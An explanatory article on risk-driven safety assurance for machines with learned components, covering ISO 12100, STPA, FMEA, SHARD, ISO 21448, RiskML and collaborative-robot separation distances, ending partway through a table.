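# Risk-driven assurance of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems: from hazard analysis to compliance evidence

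## What is a risk-driven assurance process, and why does machine learning call for one?

In engineering, assurance means giving people good reason to trust a system before they depend on it. An assurance process is risk-driven when the harm a system could do determines what engineers test, how thoroughly they test it and what evidence they must produce. Machine builders have worked this way for decades. The approach has become a research topic again because cyber-physical systems (machines in which software senses and acts on the physical world) increasingly contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

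*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job "without introducing unacceptable risks". The word "unacceptable" matters because no machine with a moving arm is free of risk. The assurance argument is therefore always about whether people know the remaining risk and can tolerate it.

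### A robot arm at a conveyor belt

*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) describes a small demonstration machine that illustrates the problem well. It is in the ARENA laboratory of Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano. A robot arm and a worker share a conveyor belt and sort the objects on it. A camera watches the belt, a machine-learning component classifies each object by shape and colour, and the arm drops it into the matching bucket. The worker demonstrates the sorting rule instead of programming it, and corrects the arm with gestures. The component keeps learning while the line runs. In Adigun and colleagues' simulated version, a deep neural network (a layered mathematical function whose many numerical weights are set by training) detects both the objects and the worker's hands, and its output feeds the controller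 that brakes the arm.

The learned part can therefore hurt the worker in two ways. It can fail to detect a hand, so the arm does not brake, or it can learn the sorting task badly and send the arm somewhere the worker did not expect.

The arm keeps its distance using speed and separation monitoring, a method from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots. The controller maintains a safety zone around the arm whose width increases with the arm's speed. Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* that a wide zone interferes with the collaboration the machine is meant for.

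ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic international standard for machine design, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. By that definition, the moving arm is itself the hazard, and a worker within its reach is in a "hazardous situation". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) follows system-safety engineers in using "hazard" slightly differently, to mean a state of the whole system that precedes an accident, such as "the arm is moving and a hand is inside the safety zone". This second definition is more useful when software determines whether that state arises.

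Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft second edition of the standard, breaks likelihood down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the arm, these are how many hours per shift hands are over the belt, how often the arm fails to stop for a hand, and the worker's chance of pulling back in time. A better network only makes the arm fail to stop less often, while slowing the arm, with no change to the network, gives the worker a better chance of pulling back and reduces the severity of the harm.

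A safety function is one whose failure can immediately raise the risk, such as braking for a hand. Putting red blocks in the red bucket is not a safety function as long as the braking works, even if the same network does both.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds. Here the claim might be that the arm will not injure a worker in this sorting cell. Compliance evidence is the set of records that a manufacturer shows an assessor, such as measured stopping times, test logs, a description of the training data and the risk assessment. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, report that producers of such systems increasingly have to use assurance cases to show authorities how they met the relevant standards. Assurance cases can be long; one preliminary safety case, for surveillance of airport surfaces,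 came to 200 pages.

### The loop of ISO 12100

ISO 12100 gives the designer five actions, in a fixed order:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse (a worker leaning across the belt to rescue a dropped part).
2. Identify the hazards and the situations that expose people to them.
3. Estimate the risk of each.
4. Evaluate that risk and decide whether it needs reducing.
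5. Eliminate the hazard, or reduce its risk with protective measures.

The designer then repeats these steps as often as necessary. The process makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a hazard nobody deals with will eventually lead to harm. The 2025 draft also requires the designer to check after each round whether the new measure has introduced a hazard. For example, a guard that keeps hands off the belt might tempt workers to reach around it.

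Protective measures also have an order of preference. Inherently safe design comes first, such as an arm too light and slow to injure anyone, followed by safeguards, then warnings and instructions. According to the draft, design comes first because built-in features are likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated". A neural network that detects hands is a safeguard, so a designer who follows the standard asks whether a different arm would make the network unnecessary before asking how good the network is.

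The 2010 edition is still the published one. According to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a notice from an Italian technical information service, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the third draft of its successor on 20 July 2026. The revision brings machine learning into the scope. The 2025 draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" among the reasons a machine may malfunction, along with power disturbances and damaged floors. An earlier technical report from ISO (2021) covers machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery, but only for applications designed to act within specific limits. It excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors, so it does not cover the camera that is supposed to stop the arm.

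### How engineers check ordinary software

ISO asks in the draft for both verification and validation of a control system that carries out a safety function. Verification shows that the system achieves the performance specified for the function. Validation shows that all the parts interact correctly and that no unintended functions occur. Both require a written description of the intended behaviour.

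The software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this a compact form, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses as the starting point for requirements on machine learning:

$$D, S \models R$$

The requirement $R$ is what people want to be true in the world. The specification $S$ is what the machine must do. The domain assumptions $D$ are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The formula means that if $D$ is true and the machine meets $S$, then $R$ follows.

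Suppose the arm had a light curtain, a row of beams that a hand interrupts, instead of a camera. The requirement $R$ is that the arm is at rest before a hand can reach it. The specification $S$ is that the controller cuts the power within 50 milliseconds of a broken beam. The domain assumptions $D$ are that hands move at no more than 2 metres per second and that the arm needs a further 200 milliseconds to stop. A hand travels at most half a metre in those 250 milliseconds, so a curtain at least that far from the arm's reach satisfies the requirement. An engineer can read the controller code, time the stop and measure the distance. If $R$ fails, either the machine did not meet $S$ or an assumption in $D$ was false, and an investigator can find out which.

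Software is an odd case in this tradition because ISO's concept of "failure", as the 2010 edition notes, does not apply to items that consist of software only. Unlike a relay, a program does not wear out, so any fault in it is there from the start. Aviation practice reflects this difference. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that aviation engineers have assigned and verified numerical safety objectives for hardware alone, while safety verification also checks that items were developed with the assigned degree of rigour. A learned component fits neither part of this arrangement because it is software, yet its most informative property is an error rate.

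### What changes with a learned component

With the camera and the network back in place, the specification becomes "report a hand whenever there is a hand in the image". That is easy to understand, but nobody can turn it into a condition on pixels, and if somebody could, the machine would not need a network. Sivakumar and colleagues describe a shift from safety that rests on requirements written by developers to safety that can rest on the examples chosen for a training set. Those examples are an incomplete substitute for a specification. If none of them shows a worker in black gloves, they do not establish how the network will respond to one. Code review does not help much, because the code is a short series of arithmetic operations and the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

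The second difficulty is that a learned component has no error rate of its own. It has one only relative to a mix of inputs. If $c$ runs over the conditions in which a hand appears, then

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{miss} \mid c)$$

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the network misses 0.1% of hands in good light and 10% in dim light. On a test set with 1% dim images, it misses about 0.2% overall. On a winter evening shift where 30% of the scenes are dim, it misses about 3.1%, fifteen times the test rate, even though its weights are unchanged. Lighting is a realistic concern, and Adigun and colleagues use workspace illuminance as their first example of a measurable property of the surroundings that affects detection.

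Retraining causes a third problem. When programmers correct an ordinary program, they change a few lines and can trace which functions depend on them. Retraining can change every weight at once, so a network that has learned to recognise black gloves may do worse on bare hands that it used to detect. Test results apply only to the version tested, so Kapusta and colleagues want monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful configuration control for as long as the system is in service. The Bolzano arm is an extreme case because its sorting component learns during the shift, and by noon it may differ from the version tested that morning.

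Standards written for conventional software have been slow to catch up with machine learning, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) observes of functional-safety standards in general. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical use.

### What "stochastic" means

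A hand detector like the arm's is usually deterministic. Once training has ended and engineers have frozen the weights, the network gives the same output for the same image every time, apart from small rounding differences on some processors and except in designs that draw random numbers on purpose. The literature often sums up the difficulties above in one word. Adigun and colleagues, for example, call the behaviour of machine-learning components "stochastic rather than deterministic", which is usually false for such a detector if taken literally.

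Randomness comes from other sources. Nobody knows in advance which scenes the camera will record. Two pictures of the same scene differ in sensor noise, and a small difference in the input can flip the output. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so the same data and code can produce different networks. If the network keeps learning in operation, its weights also depend on the gestures the worker happens to make.

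This distinction affects how much evidence a test provides. A thousand runs of the frozen network on one stored image amount to one result. Or suppose the network misses a hand in 1% of images, and the camera takes ten images before the arm arrives. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be $10^{-20}$. But if the cause is a dark sleeve against a dark belt, all ten images show the same sleeve and belt, so the network may well miss the hand in every one, and the probability stays close to 1 in 100. A second copy of the network as a backup would miss it too. The ISO draft suggests diversity of design or technology to guard against such common-cause failures, which for the arm could mean a pressure mat or a laser scanner beside the camera.

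### Why neither accuracy nor a checklist is enough

The usual way to judge a learned component is to measure its accuracy on stored data. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, hold that testing based mainly on accuracy gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. In the arm's case, one reason is that accuracy counts all mistakes alike. Mistaking an orange block for a red one means a moment's rework, but failing to detect a hand can mean a lost finger, unless the arm is at rest. Accuracy also covers only the network's output, so it leaves out the belt's speed, the braking delay and the worker's reactions. Kroll and colleagues point out that good benchmark results are properties of a component. They are necessary for a responsible design, but accidents also happen when every component meets its specification.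 For example, the arm could strike the worker even though the network detected the hand and the brake worked, because somebody had set the safety zone for a slower belt.

Checklist compliance has a different weakness, which is that it can miss hazards that are not listed. Kapusta and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that passes two separate reviews. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, and a security team tests for familiar software weaknesses. Neither asks whether a slightly altered camera image could make the robot move dangerously, because that question is on neither list. Kroll and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", where an organisation performs risk-management activities for their own sake. Checklists are still useful, because they record the lessons of past accidents. Aviation has a saying that they are written in blood, and a designer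 who ignored them would repeat those accidents, but they leave out hazards that have not yet caused one.

A risk-driven process keeps both the accuracy figures and the lists but ties each to a named harm. One weakness is that it covers only the harms that somebody thought of, and Kroll and colleagues count limited imagination among the standard reasons why organisations underestimate risk. The process also builds on existing practice. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, though engineers must supplement them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) offer one such supplement in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method for assuring a learned component. Adigun and colleagues adapt the ISO 12100 loop itself. They record the risks in an explicit model, using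 a notation called RiskML, and search simulations of the whole cell for violations. They then trace each violation back to conditions such as poor light, so that engineers can respond by retraining the network or installing a lamp.

The process has six linked parts. It begins with a *hazard*, such as a robot arm moving while a person's hand is in its safety zone. A *risk model* records when the hazard arises and what it threatens. Engineers use the model to derive a *component requirement*, for example how often the network may miss a hand, and under what lighting. Tests, simulations and operating records supply the *evidence*, and an *argument* connects that evidence to the hazard. An assessor or authority bases the *compliance decision* on this argument.

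## How are the hazards of a system with a learned component found?

Engineers have usually found hazards by brainstorming and by recalling what went wrong with similar machines, but machines with learned components are often too new for anyone to have that experience. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, therefore calls a systematic search crucial. In one of its examples, a vehicle that detects objects with a learned component can hit an object it has not detected or take evasive action for one that does not exist.

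The systematic methods differ mainly in where the analysts start, and this affects what they are likely to overlook.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide the system into components and write down what each one is for. They then list the ways each component could fail to do its job, with the cause and effect of each failure. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the level above. In the robot cell, a worn pad weakens the brake, which makes the arm stop late, and the arm can then hit a hand.

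Next, the analysts rate each failure mode to decide which ones need countermeasures. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, did this for a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and then brakes by itself. They gave each failure mode three scores from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get a risk priority number:

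$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{difficulty of detection}$$

A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the joint highest on the analysts' worksheet. An attacker posing as a sensor was rated equally severe but scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, because the analysts considered it very unlikely. They warn that the score can mislead in such cases.

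FMEA works well for a brake, but it considers one cause at a time, so analysts can miss two small deviations that are dangerous only together. It also helps little with a learned component. Most of the causes on Sulaman and colleagues' worksheet are software defects, which a code review or a test might uncover. For the hand detector, an analyst can enter "misses a hand" as the failure mode and "inadequate training" as the cause, but that doesn't show when the detector will miss a hand.

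### HAZOP and its guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with what the design is supposed to do. The technique originated in the process industries in the 1960s. A team of five or six people takes an intended behaviour, such as coolant flowing through a pipe, and applies a fixed set of guide words to it. In this example, "more", "less" and "reverse" give the deviations of too much flow, too little flow and backward flow. For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes and consequences and checks whether the design already has a safeguard.

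Software engineers have adapted the idea to flows of information. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), one such adaptation, has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Suppose a team applies them to the message "hand at this position", which the robot arm's network sends to the controller:

- *Omission*: a hand is there but no message arrives, so the arm keeps moving.
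- *Commission*: the message arrives when no hand is there. The arm stops for nothing, and if it does this forty times an hour somebody may switch the detector off.
- *Late*: the message arrives after the arm has used up its stopping distance.
- *Value*: the message puts the hand 20 centimetres from where it really is.

The guide word "early" adds little here, since a warning before the hand arrives does no harm. None of the deviations depends on a broken part, so guide words work better than FMEA for a network that gets an image wrong. The team still has to think of the causes. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, stress that SHARD depends on the analysts' creativity, and that the results lose much of their value if the finished machine differs from the design they analysed.

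### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that do not begin with a broken part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft pitches slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce that movement, so pilots pressed harder and for longer. The best remedy was to change the software to give them the missing cue.

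STPA has four steps. In the first, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to the worker. They then identify the hazards that would lead to such a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For the robot cell, these include "the arm moves while a hand is within its stopping distance" and "the arm traps part of a person's body". "The network misses a hand" is a possible cause of a hazard, so analysts leave it off the list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component this early makes other causes easy to overlook. Finally, analysts restate each hazard as a constraint, for example that the arm must be at rest whenever a hand is within its stopping distance.

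In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The worker directs the arm with gestures. The arm's controller sends it commands and receives the network's output about hands. A supervisor sets the belt speed and the width of the safety zone. Each controller has a process model, its internal representation of what it controls. For the arm's controller, this includes a record of whether the safety zone is clear.

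In the third step, the analysts look for four ways each control action could be unsafe. For the command "stop", they might write down the following.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not stop the arm when a hand enters the safety zone |
| Provided, and causes a hazard | The controller stops the arm and locks its joints while the gripper is pressing a hand against the belt frame |
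| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller stops the arm only after the hand has come within the stopping distance |
| Ended too soon or applied too long | The controller lets the arm move again while the hand is still in the safety zone |

The premature restart can happen even when no part has failed. Suppose the arm halts between the camera and the worker's hand. The network correctly reports that no hand is visible. After one second without a detection, the controller restarts the arm, as its specification requires, and the arm hits the hand. The error is in the specification, which treats "no hand visible" as "no hand there". *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows the same pattern in a spacecraft. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and its computer registered the vibration as a touchdown and switched off the thrusters in mid-air.

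In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, as with the hidden hand. Others explain why a correct command might have no effect, for example because the brakes are worn or a message is lost. The analysts use these scenarios to write more specific constraints. For instance, the controller could be required to keep the arm still until the camera can see the whole zone again, or until the worker presses a restart button outside the arm's reach.

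So analysts can use STPA to identify the situations in which a missed hand would matter, but not to predict which hands the network will miss.

### Hazards without faults

The car industry has separate standards for two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262, its functional safety standard, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when a system has no malfunction but is not good enough for the situation.

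A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the system. It can be a gap in the specification, like the arm's restart rule, or a limit on performance, like a network's difficulty detecting dark sleeves. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that makes the weakness cause hazardous behaviour, such as a worker in a dark sleeve reaching over a dark belt at dusk. If that condition never arises, the weakness may remain in the machine for years without causing harm.

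These terms suit learned components better than "fault" does. When the network misses a sleeve, the processor has computed correctly and the weights are unchanged since training, so engineers who search for a defect will probably find nothing to repair. But they can search for triggering conditions. They can reproduce dusk with a dimmer, measure the light level as a domain feature, and install a lamp or hand out bright sleeves. Cameras still work loose and cables still break, so the hardware also needs ordinary fault analysis.

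Some triggering conditions are hard to identify because they have no obvious name. A network may detect a hand in one image and miss it in another that looks the same to a person. ISO 21448 therefore treats unknown hazardous scenarios as a separate category, which developers should try to shrink.

### When the controller itself is learned

The sorting cell has a conventional controller, but other machines learn the control as well. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training favours those that earn more reward. The result is a policy $\pi$, a function from what the machine senses to what it does next. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

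$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Safety affects training only through the reward, so training does not discourage any danger that the designers leave out of the reward.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains why analysts get stuck at the second step of STPA with such a policy. A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, route planning and motor control, which pass commands to one another. A trained policy goes straight from sensor readings to actions, so there is no separate "avoid the tree" command to examine in the four ways. Analysts also can't examine every possible action in every possible situation, because there are far too many combinations.

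RL-STPA addresses this by dividing the mission into subtasks. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated delivery drone on the complete flight through a forest, then tested it on three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They treated obstacle avoidance as if it were a control action and listed four ways it could be unsafe. The drone might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there was none, react too late, or react too weakly. Nobody can read the causes of such behaviour from the policy's weights, so they looked for them by disturbing the conditions and observing where the drone failed.

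The method allows for many disturbances, including sensor noise, delayed motors and fog. The published results cover wind and different arrangements of trees.

| Wind | Flights that got past the obstacle |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. In most failures, the drone steered too weakly or, in wind, sometimes too strongly.

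In calm air, the drone got past a single tree on all 20 flights, a 100% success rate, but it came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the analysis had listed as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues still conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. That seems generous, since about one flight in twenty failed at 4.5 m/s.

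They also do not compare RL-STPA with an ordinary test programme, and an engineer who had never heard of STPA might well have tested in wind. The clearest benefit of the hazard analysis here was setting a minimum distance in advance, which exposed near misses that the success rate did not show. They propose further training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but report no results from this. They state that the method gives no formal guarantee. It can miss rare cases, and some dangers of the real forest may not exist in the simulation.

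### A robot that has to touch people

The sorting arm is safe mostly when it keeps its distance from people, but MammoBot, the robot Stefanakos and colleagues study, has to hold them. It is a two-armed research prototype that supports patients who lack the upper-body strength to stay in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients themselves because of the radiation.

The team worked with radiographers, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injuries charity to map the examination as an eight-stage workflow. They applied SHARD's guide words to the workflow to find technical and procedural deviations, then used STPA to analyse the actions of the radiographer and the patient. For example, the radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient has stopped moving, or the patient might move away before the robotic arms have returned to a safe position. Many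 of the hazards they found involved bad timing or a misread status display, with no failed component.

The team tightened all 19 of the original requirements and added eight new ones. One new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. Another, on automated perception, requires the system to show when a result such as a detected posture is still provisional. This guards against people trusting the automation too much, which the team had listed as a common user error.

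Stefanakos and colleagues believe that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. Their study does not really test this, because they used the methods for different tasks and analysed human errors only with STPA. The analysis is also based on a modelled workflow and expert opinion, so they present the requirements as a basis for later testing rather than as evidence that the robot is safe.

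### What each method misses

A fairer comparison applies several methods to the same system, as Sulaman and colleagues did with their collision avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were common to both, so each method missed at least eight that the other found. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the difference as more software errors from STPA and more component failures from FMEA. However, a different researcher applied each method, so some of the difference may come from the people.

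Other sources favour STPA more strongly. Elizebeth and colleagues cite several comparisons in which it found every cause that the older methods found, and others. Leveson says that controlled studies show it finds more causal scenarios, though she is judging her own method. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* prefers it to functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider, for each function, what happens if it is lost or goes wrong. The eight hazards that STPA missed on the collision avoidance system are a reason for caution. The sources may disagree partly because they count different things, as a method can find more causes without finding more hazards.

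*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) covers more methods, using a car's automatic emergency brake as the example. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, looks at how ordinary variations in several functions can combine into something dangerous. The paper judges the four methods with a technology acceptance model, a way of studying whether people will find a tool useful and adopt it. This helps a company choose a method its engineers will use, but it doesn't measure how many hazards each method would miss. The paper also discusses combining the methods. Sulaman and colleagues' figures support combining analyses, since their two analyses found 30 distinct hazards together, against 21 or 22 from one alone.

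### Language models as analysts

Analysing hazards by hand is slow, so engineers have begun to use large language models for it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a tool may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test ("the system should be safe"), or keep no record of which model produced which result.

Their own tool leaves less to the model. The model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates four blank entries for each command in the structure, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why that type does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type, but if it leaves a command out of the control structure, the code creates no entries for that command.

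Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with models from five vendors and obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts are hard to interpret because a longer list may contain more hazards or the same hazards split more finely. Giving the model 21 written rules, such as a rule against inventing references, raised its average safety score on 20 adversarial probes from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not help.

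The tool also analysed its own design. Using a pair of strong Claude models, it derived 18 of the 21 rules and all eight of a further set about record-keeping and security. With a weaker pair, it derived 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Stronger models evidently do better, so these figures may soon be out of date. A larger problem is that the scoring program searches for characteristic wording, which can show that an analysis mentions a topic but not that it gets the topic right. A language model used as a second judge agreed only modestly with the program, scoring 0.39 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

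Comparing the models' output with the work of human experts is a stronger test. *SAFARI* (2026) provides a benchmark for this, built from real industrial hazard analyses. Models have to describe hazardous events, rate their severity, exposure and controllability, and set safety goals. According to *SAFARI*, earlier studies mostly covered single cases or systems and offered no large-scale benchmark of this kind. However, a test based on expert answers may penalize a model for finding a hazard the experts overlooked.

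For now, the evidence supports using a language model to supplement human hazard analysis, with engineers checking its suggestions and adding the good ones to their list. There is much less evidence for replacing the human analysis, since none of these scores measures how many real hazards a model misses.

### Is the list complete?

No method can show that analysts have found every hazard, because each is thorough only about the parts, intended behaviours or control actions that people listed beforehand. If nobody thinks of the cleaner who reaches under the belt at night, she will not be in the control structure, and analysts can fill in the whole table without considering her. There is partial evidence about how much these lists leave out.

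*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal pattern for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check the structure of the analysis and spot gaps. Reviewers can use it to find missing scenarios that involve what the control structure diagram shows, but not to find anything the diagram itself leaves out.

Two independent analyses can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If two analyses find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards and share $m$ of them, the same reasoning gives an estimated total of

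$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With Sulaman and colleagues' figures, this is 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards. The two analyses found 30 between them, so about six would still be missing. The formula assumes that the analyses are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But both analysts tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also depends on which hazards count as the same. If a stricter reader accepted only nine matches instead of 13, it would rise to 51. Tetteh and colleagues had this problem when they compared the output of different models. They found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement when they matched hazards by meaning than when they matched them by shared words.

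Another check is to give analysts the design of a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions such a blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute, which compared several methods on a high-pressure coolant injection system. This tests the methods against a real event, but success on one accident is little evidence that a method would find other hazards.

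Time and money also limit how far analysts follow up the hazards they find. Elizebeth and colleagues studied electric air taxis flying between London Heliport and Silverstone, and identified 317 unsafe control actions. They developed loss scenarios for the 110 with the highest priority, which produced 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they had 124 high-priority requirements. Of these, 56 had no counterpart in existing aviation rules or procedures, so a checklist based on those rules would have missed them. They did not look for causes of the other 207 unsafe control actions. Ranking is a sensible way to use limited time, but the hazard record should mark the entries that nobody has followed up, or a later reader may assume they are harmless.

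## How is a risk written down so that it can be tested?

A hazard analysis produces sentences such as "the arm moves while a hand is within its stopping distance". Before engineers can test for this hazard, they have to decide which conditions to vary, what to measure and which measurements count as a violation. Adigun and colleagues record these decisions in an extended version of RiskML, a risk modelling language.

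RiskML began in a different field, open-source software. *Modelling Risks in Open Source Software Component Selection* (Siena, Morandini and Susi, 2014) assesses the risks a company takes when it builds on such software. In an example from a related paper, *Quantifying the Impact of OSS Adoption Risks* by Costal, Gross and colleagues, a software project closes four feature requests a month and leaves three pending, which can indicate that outsiders have little chance of contributing. This situation exposes the company to an event, the rejection of its contributions, which harms its goal of influencing how the software develops.

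### The entry for the robot arm

The robot version keeps this chain and adds the domain feature, a measurable property of the surroundings that affects a learned component. The table combines entries from Adigun and colleagues with entries from Camilli and colleagues, who call the situation "close interaction".

| Element | Meaning | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Circumstances in which the risk exists | Close collaboration |
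| Indicator | Sign that the situation holds | Human and robot are in the shared space |
| Domain feature | Property of the surroundings that affects the learned component | Illuminance, 100 to 10,000 lux; human speed, 0 to 2 m/s; robot speed, 0.5 to 2 m/s |
| Event | Change that can help or harm a goal | Insufficient distance |
| Condition | Measurable test of whether the event has happened | Distance between human and robot is below a threshold *x* |
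| Goal | What somebody wants to achieve or maintain | Contact does not happen |
| Impact | How much the event affects the goal | High |
| Likelihood | How probable the event is in this situation | To be estimated |

Close collaboration exposes the cell to insufficient distance, which affects the goal of avoiding contact. That goal supports the higher goal of successful collaboration, which in turn supports trust between worker and machine.

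The links between events and goals need as much care as the entries. In a second example from Camilli and colleagues, online training exposes the cell to poor AI quality, which affects the goal of accurate learning. But bad training can also send the arm somewhere the worker did not expect. An analyst who draws only the link to accurate learning would therefore treat a safety problem as a quality problem.

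### Why test with domain features instead of pixels?

Searching the network's pixel inputs directly is a poor way to find dangerous images, because a 640 by 480 colour image consists of 921,600 numbers and almost every combination of them looks like static. Small deliberate changes to real photographs can also make a network err, but Adigun and colleagues object that such inputs are often unrealistic and therefore hard to draw conclusions from.

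With domain features, the tester chooses a light level, a hand speed and a robot speed, and the simulator renders the images the camera would record. Each test then represents a scene that could occur in the cell. The results are also easier to act on than a list of 921,600 pixel values. If the arm fails to stop when the light is below 150 lux, for example, engineers can install a lamp.

The ranges need justification, because nobody tests outside them. Adigun and colleagues give 100 to 10,000 lux as an example range for illuminance, but their example test result shows that violations are very likely when illuminance is below 100 lux. A team that kept to the range would not have run those simulations.

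Leaving out a relevant feature does more damage. Suppose the simulated worker always has bare forearms, and the network misses 0.1% of bare arms but 10% of arms in dark sleeves (both figures are invented). The tests show a miss rate of 0.1%. In a factory where one worker in five wears dark sleeves, the real rate is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the tested rate, and more simulations of bare arms won't reveal the difference. If the simulator does vary the sleeves but nobody records them, the misses appear in the results, but they look random or engineers blame them on a recorded feature that happens to vary with the sleeves.

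In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) list the difficulty of modelling the operating domain completely enough as one source of uncertainty in specifying such systems. They call it "ontological uncertainty" when a model leaves out something relevant entirely, and they argue that resolving it takes measures from outside the system. For the arm, this could mean watching a real shift and recording what people wear.

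Including every conceivable feature isn't practical either. With ten values per feature, three features give 1,000 combinations and eight give 100 million.

### From "insufficient distance" to a number

The threshold *x* in the condition comes from ISO/TS 15066. Its protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

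Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculate it for a KUKA arm that moves at up to 1 m/s. A depth camera and a neural network locate the worker's joints. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react to a stop command and another 0.43 seconds to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.53 s = 0.85 m |
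| $S_r$ | Distance the arm covers before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the arm covers while braking | 0.5 m/s × 0.43 s = 0.22 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.0001 m |

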